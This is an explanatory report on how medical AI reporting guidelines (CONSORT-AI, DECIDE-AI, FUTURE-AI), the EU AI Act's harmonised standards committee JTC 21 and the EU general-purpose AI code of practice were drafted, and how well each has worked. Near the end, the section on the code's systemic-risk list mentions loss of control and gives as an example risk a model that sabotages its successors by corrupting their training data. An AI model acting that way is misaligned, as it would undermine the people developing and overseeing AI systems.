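Outsiders can check a published medical trial more easily than they can tell whether a company follows NIST's framework, because they can compare the article with a list of what it should contain. One of the most widely used of these lists, known as reporting guidelines, is CONSORT, a checklist for randomised controlled trials, which assign participants to treatments by chance. It dates from 1996, and its 2010 edition has 25 items. In 2020 an international group published CONSORT-AI, which adds items for trials of AI systems. The group chose the new items with the help of a Delphi survey, and reviewers have since checked well over a hundred trials against CONSORT-AI.

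### How the group wrote CONSORT-AI

An AI system is harder to describe in a trial report than a drug and its dose, because its results may depend on the software version, the quality of the scans it receives and how the doctor uses its answer. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) describe how their group decided which of these details a trial report must include in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*.

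In May 2019 the organisers found 316 AI trials in the main US registry, of which 62 had finished and only seven had published results. They took ideas from these seven and from an earlier review of diagnostic AI, consulted 19 outside experts, and drew up 29 candidate items.

In September 2019 the organisers invited 169 people to a two-round online Delphi, including doctors, statisticians, computer scientists, company staff, journal editors, regulators and patients. Panel members rated each item from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant "important and critical". The first round drew 103 responses and the second 91. The panel started from the organisers' list instead of an open question, but members proposed 12 additions.

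In January 2020, 31 of the participants, a much smaller group than the Delphi panel, met for two days in Birmingham to decide which of the 41 candidate items to include. For each item, they saw the Delphi scores and comments, discussed it, adjusted the wording if they wished, and voted anonymously on handheld devices. An item needed 80 per cent of the votes, a threshold the organisers had fixed beforehand.

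Fourteen items passed. They came from about 16 of the 41 candidates, because the group had merged some candidates and split another. Another 34 people then tried out the draft checklist, and the organisers changed only the wording afterwards.

### An item that passed and a topic that did not

One of the 14 items almost failed. It requires researchers to describe how they assessed and handled missing or poor-quality input data. In a trial of software that reads heart tracings, for example, they should report how many recordings were too distorted to use and what happened to those patients. At the first vote, 77 per cent wanted to include the item. If all 31 people voted, that was 24 votes, one short of the 25 needed. After a long discussion, the group reworded the item, agreed unanimously to vote again, and passed it with 97 per cent. Rewording an item that narrowly fails is sensible, but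 it means the group still had some discretion despite the fixed threshold.

The group also discussed "continuously evolving" AI at length, referring to systems that keep learning from new data while in use. It left the topic out because the field was young and health care had no tangible examples, and promised to return to it later. This was reasonable in early 2020, but the omission also resulted from a drawback of building a checklist largely from existing trials. NIST's rule of listing only documented risks has the same drawback.

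### Two panels built differently

DECIDE-AI covers an earlier stage of research, when doctors first use a system on real patients in a small study. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, recruited 151 experts from 18 countries and 20 types of stakeholder. FUTURE-AI is broader, with recommendations on how to design, test and run medical AI as well as how to report on it. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023) describes a consortium of 117 experts from 50 countries, as does the version published in the BMJ (2025).

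| | CONSORT-AI | DECIDE-AI | FUTURE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 103, then 91 | 123, then 138 | 72, with 44 more invited later |
| Final decision | 31 people, 80% threshold | 16 people, 80% threshold | Online vote of the whole consortium; under 5% disagreed with any item |
| Result | 14 new items | 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones | 30 recommendations |
| Left out | Continuously evolving AI | Health economics, interpretability, users' trust | Routine tests against adversarial attacks; clinical evaluation by third parties |

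Vasey and colleagues included open questions, which many Delphi organisers skip, and received almost 44,000 words in reply. The ratings were less informative, since only the two health economics items, out of 54 on the first list, had a median below 7. Experts tend to rate nearly every sensible reporting item as critical, so a large panel helps more with finding omissions than with shortening the list.

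Items needed 80 per cent agreement, so four members of DECIDE-AI's 16-person consensus group could block one. The group left out interpretability (whether users can understand why a system gave its answer) and users' trust, mainly because researchers have no accepted way to measure either. Vasey and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to be conservative, since only widely accepted ideas reach the threshold.

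Eighteen specialists from five European projects on medical imaging drafted 55 recommendations for FUTURE-AI under six principles, whose initials spell "FUTURE". A survey of the enlarged consortium cut these to 22. Its members also pointed out that the principles missed matters such as data privacy, so the organisers added a "general" category, which helped bring the total to 30. Few members disagreed in the final vote, but this is a poor measure of how controversial the subject was, because seven rounds of revision had already removed or softened the disputed points. Many experts regarded adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool a system) as a matter for cybersecurity. The consortium also decided that third-party evaluation was impractical at scale, especially where resources are scarce, so FUTURE-AI leaves developers free to evaluate their own products.

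### How closely trials follow the items

*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) examined 65 trials from the two years after CONSORT-AI appeared. The median trial met 90 per cent of the checklist and 86 per cent of its 14 AI items. Only ten trials cited CONSORT-AI, and 41 cited no reporting guideline.

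The high scores are weak evidence that the guideline changed anything. Trials that cited no guideline still had a median score of 84 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for those that cited CONSORT-AI, and researchers who cite a checklist are probably more careful anyway. The review had no comparison group from before 2020, and scores did not rise over the period. Some items are also easy to meet, such as stating what the system was for, which every trial did.

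The newest review found worse reporting. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, examined 74 reports of trials published between 2022 and April 2026, all but one of which concerned language models. Together, the reports met 49 per cent of the applicable AI items. The nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI met 64 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the rest.

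| What the report should describe | 65 AI trials (Martindale and colleagues) | 74 generative AI reports (Ko and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| The system's output | 100% | 95% |
| How the output contributed to decisions | 100% | 51% |
| Analysis of the system's errors | 77% | 36% |
| Which input data were eligible | 74% | 4% |
| Handling of poor-quality or missing input | 63% | 0% |
| Access to the system or its code | 42% | 42% |
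| Version of the algorithm | 20% | 23% |

The two reviews used different scoring rules, which explains part of the gap. Martindale and colleagues counted an item that did not apply to a trial as met, while Ko and colleagues excluded it. Ko and colleagues also broke each item into separate questions and gave credit only if a report addressed all the relevant ones. They split the item on poor-quality input, for example, into eight questions, and it scored only 5 per cent even with partial credit.

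Reviewers can disagree even when they use the same items. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, scored 41 trials that another team had already assessed. Cohen's kappa between the two teams was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so small differences between reviews mean little.

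The result for the algorithm's version is more solid, since reporting was about equally poor under both scoring rules. Companies update their software, so a hospital that buys a system cannot tell whether an old trial applies to the product on sale unless the report identifies the version.

### Journals have rarely required it

Editors or staff from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, the *BMJ* and the Lancet group contributed to CONSORT-AI, and the working group later contacted editors of more than 110 journals. But of the 52 journals that published the trials in Martindale and colleagues' review, two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it, while 28 required the general CONSORT checklist.

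Later surveys of other specialties found similar results. In *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals*, 97 of 100 journals mentioned AI in their instructions to authors, but only one endorsed a reporting guideline for AI studies, requiring CONSORT-AI and its companion for trial protocols, SPIRIT-AI. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* also found one journal that required such guidelines, and cites a 2023 study that found two among 117 radiology journals.

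Requiring CONSORT-AI might improve reporting, but the evidence is thin. Only two of the 65 trials appeared in journals that required it, and both met every item. Trials in journals that required the general CONSORT checklist met a median of 86 per cent of the AI items, against 79 per cent elsewhere, even though that checklist contains none of them. Strict editing may therefore matter as much as which guideline a journal requires. Martindale and colleagues suggest that submission systems could automatically send authors the right checklist.

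CONSORT-AI has done better as a reference document. The World Health Organization and the medical regulators of the United States and the United Kingdom have all referred to it.

### Disclosure is not safety

Liu and colleagues report that participants repeatedly raised safety in the Delphi comments and at the meeting, because an AI system can make errors that people do not notice and repeat them in many hospitals. The resulting CONSORT-AI item requires researchers to describe any analysis of the system's errors. Because researchers who did no such analysis need only explain why, a trial can meet every item in CONSORT-AI and still test a dangerous system.

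Researchers can follow the CONSORT-AI checklist completely without comparing how well a system works in different groups of patients. They could miss, for example, that software for reading mammograms overlooks 5 per cent of cancers in one group of women and 15 per cent in another. Liu and colleagues encouraged such comparisons in their discussion but did not make them one of the 14 items. Vasey and colleagues state that following DECIDE-AI does not show that a study's methods were good.

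Disclosure is still useful because a regulator who reads that nobody analysed a trial's errors knows to ask for that analysis. FUTURE-AI goes further by recommending that developers test for bias, check performance at each site and audit systems after release. But it is voluntary and sets no limit on acceptable error.

### Patients on the panels

Patients had a small role in all three projects. CONSORT-AI lists three "patient partners" among its contributors. Even if all three attended the meeting, they would have needed at least four other votes to block an item. DECIDE-AI lists one patient representative among its 23 named authors. FUTURE-AI recruited patient advocates in its sixth round, after the consortium had agreed on 30 recommendations and drafted the article.

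Patients and the public can have a larger role. The project behind *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, which also used a Delphi process, included them as both co-investigators and participants.

Reporting is particularly poor in trials where patients or other laypeople use the AI themselves. Ko and colleagues found that all 23 reports on systems for clinicians fully explained how the output contributed to decisions, but only 6 of 38 reports on systems for laypeople did. The explanation of the reporting item on this mostly describes professionals interpreting a result, and its example is a doctor deciding whether to remove a skin lesion. However, nobody has shown that including more patients on the panel would have prevented the poor reporting.

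### What language models exposed

CONSORT-AI's items on input data suit a scan or a heart tracing, whose quality researchers can define in advance. The item that passed on the second vote in Birmingham fits language models poorly, because a patient typing a question into a chatbot may leave out a symptom or describe it badly, and each reply leads to new input that nobody can screen beforehand. Ko and colleagues would keep the item but adapt it so that researchers state which inputs are inadmissible, such as identifiable patient information sent to a public website, and how they excluded them.

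The problem of models that change during a trial, which the Birmingham group set aside, has also returned in a different form. Commercial language models can change without learning from each patient, because their developers update them, often without public notes. The name "GPT-4" alone covers several versions that perform differently. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should report a change of version, but they may not know that one has happened.

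Its items also omit the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a developer gives a language model, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. Both affect the answers, but only 20 of the 74 reports disclosed the system prompt. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers repeatedly gave GPT-4o four emergency cases. When the cases included physical examination findings, the model's leading diagnosis was right every time at a temperature of 0 but 89 per cent of the time at 1. The average number of different diagnoses it produced rose from 4.5 to about 26.

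Together, two newer guidelines, TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLAIM-GEN, fill many of these gaps, but neither was written for randomised trials. Ko and colleagues therefore want a formal extension of CONSORT-AI, which would need its own consensus process. The original CONSORT-AI process took 16 months from registry search to publication. At that pace, a panel that began work in late 2026 would publish in early 2028. The number of reports that Ko and colleagues found had already risen from two in 2023 to 39 in 2025.

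## The European standards committee for the AI Act

In June 2021, two private associations of national standards bodies, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC), set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to write the standards that support the AI Act. Following these standards is the simplest way for companies that sell high-risk AI in Europe to show that they have obeyed the law. Companies will therefore find them harder to ignore than CONSORT-AI, which medical journals are free to ignore and most do. By October 2026 only one of JTC 21's standards for the Act had legal effect, and legislators had postponed the high-risk rules partly because the others were late.

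The Act needs standards because its requirements are deliberately general. Since 1985, EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies. For example, the AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no figure or method of measurement.

### How the committee works

CEN and CENELEC have members in the 27 EU states and seven other countries, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye. These national bodies appoint the committee's experts. Organisations from more than 20 countries take part, according to *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), the committee's presentation to national governments. The Danish standards body provides the secretariat. Five working groups cover strategy, operations, engineering, societal questions and cybersecurity.

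A draft normally passes through four stages:

1. The experts in a working group write the text and discuss it until they reach consensus.
2. CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry. National bodies have twelve weeks to vote on the draft and send in comments, including those they collect from the public.
3. The working group goes through the comments and revises the text.
4. In a formal vote, the national bodies accept or reject the final version.

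Every national body must then adopt the standard as its own without changing it.

JTC 21 shares some projects with SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, which writes international standards. SC 42 leads the work on the logging standard, for instance, which covers the records that a system keeps of its own operation.

The European Commission requests the standards and judges the results, but does not write them. In reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the Commission said that seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law and review drafts but have no vote. When a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against a list of criteria. For example, the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and other people must be able to repeat the tests. The Commission publishes a standard's reference in the Official Journal only if the standard passes,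 and the presumption of conformity comes with that publication.

### What a company gains by following a standard

The Act treats software for shortlisting job applicants, for example, as high-risk. Article 17 requires a company that sells such software to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing and testing the product, handling data, monitoring the product after sale and reporting serious incidents. If the company follows a recognised standard, an authority that doubts its procedures has to explain why they are not sufficient.

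The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that a standard covers. A company that follows the quality management standard still has to show in some other way that its software is accurate and that people can oversee it.

Applying a standard also spares some companies an outside inspection. Most makers of high-risk systems can check their own compliance. Makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do so only if they have applied harmonised standards, or other specifications that the Commission recognises, for requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. Otherwise they must pay an independent body to inspect the system. JTC 21 has not finished those standards, so for now makers of biometric systems cannot check their own compliance in practice.

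### Why the ISO standards were not enough

JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting standards that SC 42 had already written. ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, both looked suitable.

The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17. It found "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act understand risk and in the purpose of their management systems. ISO's general guide to risk management, on which ISO/IEC 23894 builds, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the organisation's objectives. The Act, like NIST, defines risk as a combination of likelihood and severity, and it is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

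Suppose the shortlisting software wrongly rejects 1,000 qualified applicants a year, and hardly any of them learn why. A company that assesses risk only to its own objectives might expect one or two complaints and rate the risk as low. Under the Act's definition of risk, the harm to the 1,000 applicants counts whether or not they complain.

ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their systems affect individuals and society, so the contrast is not quite that sharp. But the organisation decides how much weight to give that assessment, and it can leave out listed safeguards if it justifies doing so. Adam Leon Smith explains in the newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that a harmonised standard may not leave such choices to the organisation. ISO/IEC 23894 contains only guidance, so an inspector would have no requirements to check.

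The Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final text of the Act. JTC 21 approved a project for its own quality management standard that October, 17 months after the Commission first asked for one.

### The missed deadlines

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| June 2025 | Commission revises the request; the new deadline is August 2026 |
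| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC aim to deliver by the end of 2026 |
| 24 July 2026 | EU publishes a law postponing the high-risk rules |
| 14 October 2026 | First standard gains legal effect |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for uses such as hiring and policing (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI built into regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

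In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. That September, the committee gave governments three reasons for the delay: the standards were complex and the first of their kind, reaching consensus among many interests took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. The experts' inexperience was partly a result of the committee encouraging newcomers to join.

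The original timetable was also very short. The Commission allowed 23 months, whereas European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The reform the Commission proposed in October 2026 would cut that average only to four years.

### The October 2025 measures

CEN and CENELEC each have a technical board that oversees their standards programmes. On 30 September 2025 the boards froze new JTC 21 projects unrelated to the Commission's request. They met again from 14 to 16 October and changed the procedure in two ways.

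The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments". According to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), the drafts dealt mainly with trustworthiness, datasets and bias.

The boards also allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without a formal vote if the national bodies had approved it at the enquiry. Suppose several national bodies approve a draft on bias but comment that its tests overlook disabled people. Normally, the working group would address the comment, and the national bodies would see the revised text before their final vote. Under the shortcut, JTC 21 would publish the draft and address the comment in the next version, which it promised to start immediately.

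In CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the boards argued that companies needed the standards to prepare for the Act and that the measures were exceptional and temporary. They also said that the enquiry would stay open to everyone and that they had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers and other interests.

Leaders of several of the standards, who were themselves helping to write them, asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process, as MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* reported. According to CMS, the critics thought that using a smaller group of drafters and fewer steps weakened the principle of consensus and was likely to do serious harm to standardisation.

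Who was right depends largely on why the drafts were late. If the main cause was inexperience, a few experienced drafters could quickly turn agreed ideas into usable text, and little would be lost. If the experts disagreed about substance, the small group could finish on time only by choosing a side, and the losing side would have one round of comments to object. Such disagreement is most likely over bias and datasets. An error would also be hard to undo, because once the Commission has recognised a standard, a government or the European Parliament must formally object to have it reconsidered.

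The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces for the committee, reported in November that the chair of JTC 21 had drawn up an implementation plan with the project leaders to take account of their concerns. It also reported on the work's progress.

| Standard | State in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Public enquiry open until 22 January 2026 |
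| Risk management | Working group still dealing with requests to reconsider parts of the text |
| Trustworthiness framework, in two parts | New scope agreed for each part; drafting under way |
| Datasets; bias | Working drafts tentatively expected in December |
| Cybersecurity | With the committee's leaders and the Commission for preview |
| Logging (led by ISO) | International ballot due to open on 18 November |

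The quality management standard was the only one finished by October 2026, and the small drafting group contributed little to it. Its working group had agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting opened. At least one other standard has advanced since. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the first part of the trustworthiness framework had reached national catalogues as a draft by July 2026. But the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, listed every standard except the quality management one as still under development, with ten weeks left in the year the boards had promised to deliver them.

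### The postponement

By then the European Union had postponed the deadline that had justified the hurry. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which delayed the high-risk rules, appeared nine days before the first of them were due to apply. Its recitals give the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and inspection bodies as reasons for the change. JTC 21's difficulties therefore helped to delay legal duties that an elected parliament had approved, although no legislator had given the committee the power to delay them.

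As a fallback, the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Its October proposal would clarify when it may use common specifications in general.

The legislators also told the Commission to request further standards from the standards bodies for companies that must obey both the AI Act and other product laws, such as those on machinery. These new standards have to build on the AI Act standards, most of which do not exist yet.

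### What consensus did to one standard

Outsiders can see only part of how the consensus process changed the quality management standard, because CEN and CENELEC keep working documents confidential. They can compare the enquiry draft of October 2025, prEN 18286, with the ISO texts it drew on and with the scope of the final standard, EN 18286:2026.

The draft borrowed its vocabulary from ISO's management standards but redefined "quality". In ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, quality is about meeting the requirements of customers as well as the law. In prEN 18286, it means complying with every requirement of the AI Act that applies to the company, so a company could satisfy its customers completely and still fail to meet the standard. Leon Smith notes that this definition surprises many people.

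The drafters also adapted ISO's definition of an "interested party", which covers anyone an organisation's decisions might affect. The draft, reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), adds notes clarifying that the term includes people affected by an AI system and the bodies that enforce fundamental rights. The change reflects the same difference over risk, which the drafters again resolved in favour of the Act.

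The draft put the practical steps for consulting those people in an "informative" annex, whose advice companies need not follow to conform. The main text did require companies to address risks to fundamental rights. A maker of shortlisting software would therefore have to consider discrimination, but could claim conformity without using the annex's procedures for asking job applicants about it. Standards committees often reach agreement by placing a disputed subject in an informative annex, but the confidentiality rules make it impossible to tell whether that happened here.

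Other parts of the draft seem to accommodate particular groups. Two annexes match its clauses to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, which helps companies that have already adopted those standards. The drafters avoided requirements that would be unsuitable for small firms. They also included a short clause on environmental sustainability. Article 17 does not mention this subject, but in 2019 the Commission's expert group wanted companies to consider it.

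The scope changed after the enquiry. The draft covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system for organisations that provide AI. The final version, in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), leaves out "improvement" and adds that the standard is primarily for organisations that supply high-risk systems, in any sector. Both changes bring the scope closer to Article 17, which applies only to high-risk systems and does not require companies to keep improving their procedures, an idea that comes from ISO. The committee may still have kept the draft's separate clause on improvement.

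The revision also suggests that EN 18286 did not use the October shortcut, which would have left comments for the next version. CEN's catalogue lists 11 June 2026 as the end of the formal approval stage, but does not make clear whether the national bodies held a second vote.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that it "changes everything", which is premature because the duties it supports do not begin until December 2027 and no company can yet have relied on it in a dispute. The postponement law also lets all small and medium-sized firms meet Article 17 in a simplified way, which only the smallest could do before, so many of the firms the drafters had in mind may never need the full standard.

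### Who takes part

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, published a study of the committee in early 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting and that big technology firms in particular had too many seats. The Commission replied that it held no official statistics, but cited a survey that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. In that survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

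The survey does not settle the dispute, because its results depend on who answered the questionnaire and how they described themselves. An "independent" may be a consultant whose clients are technology companies, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name their clients. A headcount also counts an academic who attends twice a year the same as a company employee who drafts text every week, so companies could be a minority of the members and still do most of the writing.

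Outsiders cannot produce a better count because the platform the committee uses shows no affiliation for experts except the national body that appointed them. The committee's code of conduct also forbids participants who share information from meetings to reveal other participants' identities or employers without consent. By contrast, the names and employers of the members of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group were public.

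The Commission defends a large role for industry on the grounds that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes specialist knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is a good argument for including companies, but it does not show how many there should be. A company that helps write the standard authorities will use to judge its products has an interest in making that standard easy to meet.

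Under EU law, the Commission tries to balance this by funding four organisations to represent groups that could not otherwise afford to take part in years of meetings.

| Organisation | Represents | Average yearly EU grant, for all standards work | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on quality and risk management |
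| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work without joining technical discussions |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the children's rights group 5Rights and the non-profit Algorithm Audit also participate actively. ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that its experts worked on EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements.

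The task group on inclusiveness was set up in January 2023. It publishes a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and proposed changes to the committee's practice after its survey. These efforts have given civil society more influence than it usually has in standards work, including the leadership of a key working group. But the Commission's evaluation of European standardisation found that the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a lack of specialist skills still hold civil society organisations back. Speeding up the work by concentrating it in a small group is likely to favour members who can attend at short notice, and these are more often company staff than volunteers.

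### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to ensure that the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents became public, and to apply rules like those for its own expert groups. Anjinho (2025) opened an inquiry on 26 September.

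The legal argument rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private bodies write them. In 2024 it ruled that the public interest in free access to the law requires the Commission to disclose such standards on request. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the process of writing them should be open too.

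The Commission answered that a draft has no legal effect until it is referenced in the Official Journal, so the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts or minutes. It said releasing them would also harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It added that the rules on expert groups require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs.

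That last point is sound, but it does not address the main request, because publishing a list of members and their employers would exclude nobody. The argument about legal effect is stronger as law than as policy, because the public has the most reason to know who is writing a rule while the rule can still change.

In the April 2026 letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest could also require the release of minutes and participant lists. Anjinho also asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

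In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision dated 25 November 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to bring in more civil society organisations. Anjinho nevertheless urged it to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The Ombudsman cannot enforce them and has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private. The Commission has more influence over both bodies. It helps to fund them, and its request for the AI standards already requires them to report every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society. It could ask them to include a count of experts by type of employer in the same report.

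## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI and its list of systemic risks

JTC 21's standards concern high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, when no harmonised standard for such models existed. As a stopgap, the Act provided for a code of practice that companies could follow to show they were complying. Independent experts wrote it in nine months, with support from the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

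Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and adopt a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act defines these as risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that could do large-scale damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition leaves open which risks qualify, so the experts drew up a list, which began with six entries and ended with four. Discrimination was on the list until March 2025, and its removal caused one of the sharpest disputes over the code.

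### Thirteen authors and a thousand commenters

The AI Office appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs to run four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. It wanted independent experts and excluded people with financial interests. The appointees included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The nine who led the groups on systemic risk signed the final safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

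Around 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). They sent in 427 submissions before the first draft, 354 on the first and 336 on the second. They could also speak and answer polls at working group meetings.

Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft. The survey form, the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), asked them to rate each measure on a four-step scale, from deleting it to leaving it almost as it was. They had 2,000 characters to explain an opinion on transparency or copyright, but only 500 (about 80 words) for one on systemic risk. Because the AI Office kept the answers confidential, outsiders cannot trace a change in the code to the comment that prompted it, whereas anyone can compare ITI's letter to NIST with what NIST published.

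The commenters had no vote. The code's drafters could drop a risk despite hundreds of objections, or keep one that most commenters disliked, whereas members of the High-Level Expert Group and JTC 21 had to agree on a text among themselves. This let the drafters work quickly, and they published the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline but three weeks before the rules began to apply.

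The drafters still needed the AI Office and the AI Board, where the member states' governments sit, to judge the code adequate. Signing was voluntary, so the code would have achieved little if the largest developers had stayed away. Developers could refuse to sign a text they disliked, while campaign groups could only criticise it, and this gave developers bargaining power that was not in any rule of procedure.

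Developers also had their own workshops, one of which fed into the first draft, with more in later rounds. All participants received the minutes. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced further workshops for developers and governments, and said the chairs "plan to invite" civil society and companies that build on the models to others. Corporate Europe Observatory, which also criticised the membership of JTC 21, argued that the arrangement gave developers privileged access.

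Meeting developers separately made sense because they know most about how to test their own models and may not discuss weaknesses in front of a thousand people. But that does not explain why the other groups had to wait until the last round for workshops of their own. They could read in the minutes what developers had asked for, but only after the discussion was over.

### From six risks to four

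| Text | Named systemic risks | Position of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Named |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Named, but only if illegal |
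| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | On a list of optional risks |
| Final text, 10 July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | An example of a risk to consider |

The first draft listed six systemic risks, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. A month later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) merged automated AI research into loss of human oversight. It also narrowed the entry on discrimination to illegal discrimination and excluded deliberate misuse.

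The drafters explained that a risk had to fit the Act's definition of systemic risk to be listed. They also considered how fast the harm could spread, whether it was reversible, whether a few people could cause it, whether international reports already recognised it, and whether developers had ways to test for it. Although discrimination made the list, the last consideration favours dangers that developers already study, much as CONSORT-AI's checklist favoured features of existing trials.

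The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) removed it from the list and rewrote the entry on manipulation. In December that entry had covered election interference and campaigns that distort public debate. The March version covered distorting people's behaviour so that they make decisions that cause significant harm on a large scale, with large-scale fraud as an example.

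Suppose a company's newest model gives lower marks to job applications written in a particular dialect. The code's second draft required the company to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk and analyse it. The third draft required this only if the company could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. If an older, weaker model marked down the same applications, the company could conclude that the risk was not specific to those capabilities and end its analysis.

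The final text is slightly broader. Signatories must always assess the four named risks. They must also list other risks that might be systemic, starting from five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights. The examples include discrimination, breaches of privacy and sexual images made without consent. Each signatory then decides which of the listed risks meet the Act's definition, so it must consider discrimination but has to analyse it in depth only if it concludes that the risk is systemic.

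For each named risk, the third draft required companies to provide at least one scenario of how the harm could come about and a set of risk "tiers", including one they consider unacceptable. One example was a model that sabotages its successors by corrupting their training data. The drafters had earlier wanted companies to define tiers on a common scale where possible, but dropped this as too rigid. Two companies can therefore consider different levels of risk unacceptable, as two organisations using NIST's framework can choose different risk tolerances.

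### The argument over fundamental rights

A week after the third draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (CDT, 2025) that the draft made some risks optional. The drafters had apparently read "specific to the high-impact capabilities" as excluding dangers that weaker models also pose. They had also written that other parts of the AI Act, or laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets, dealt better with the optional risks.

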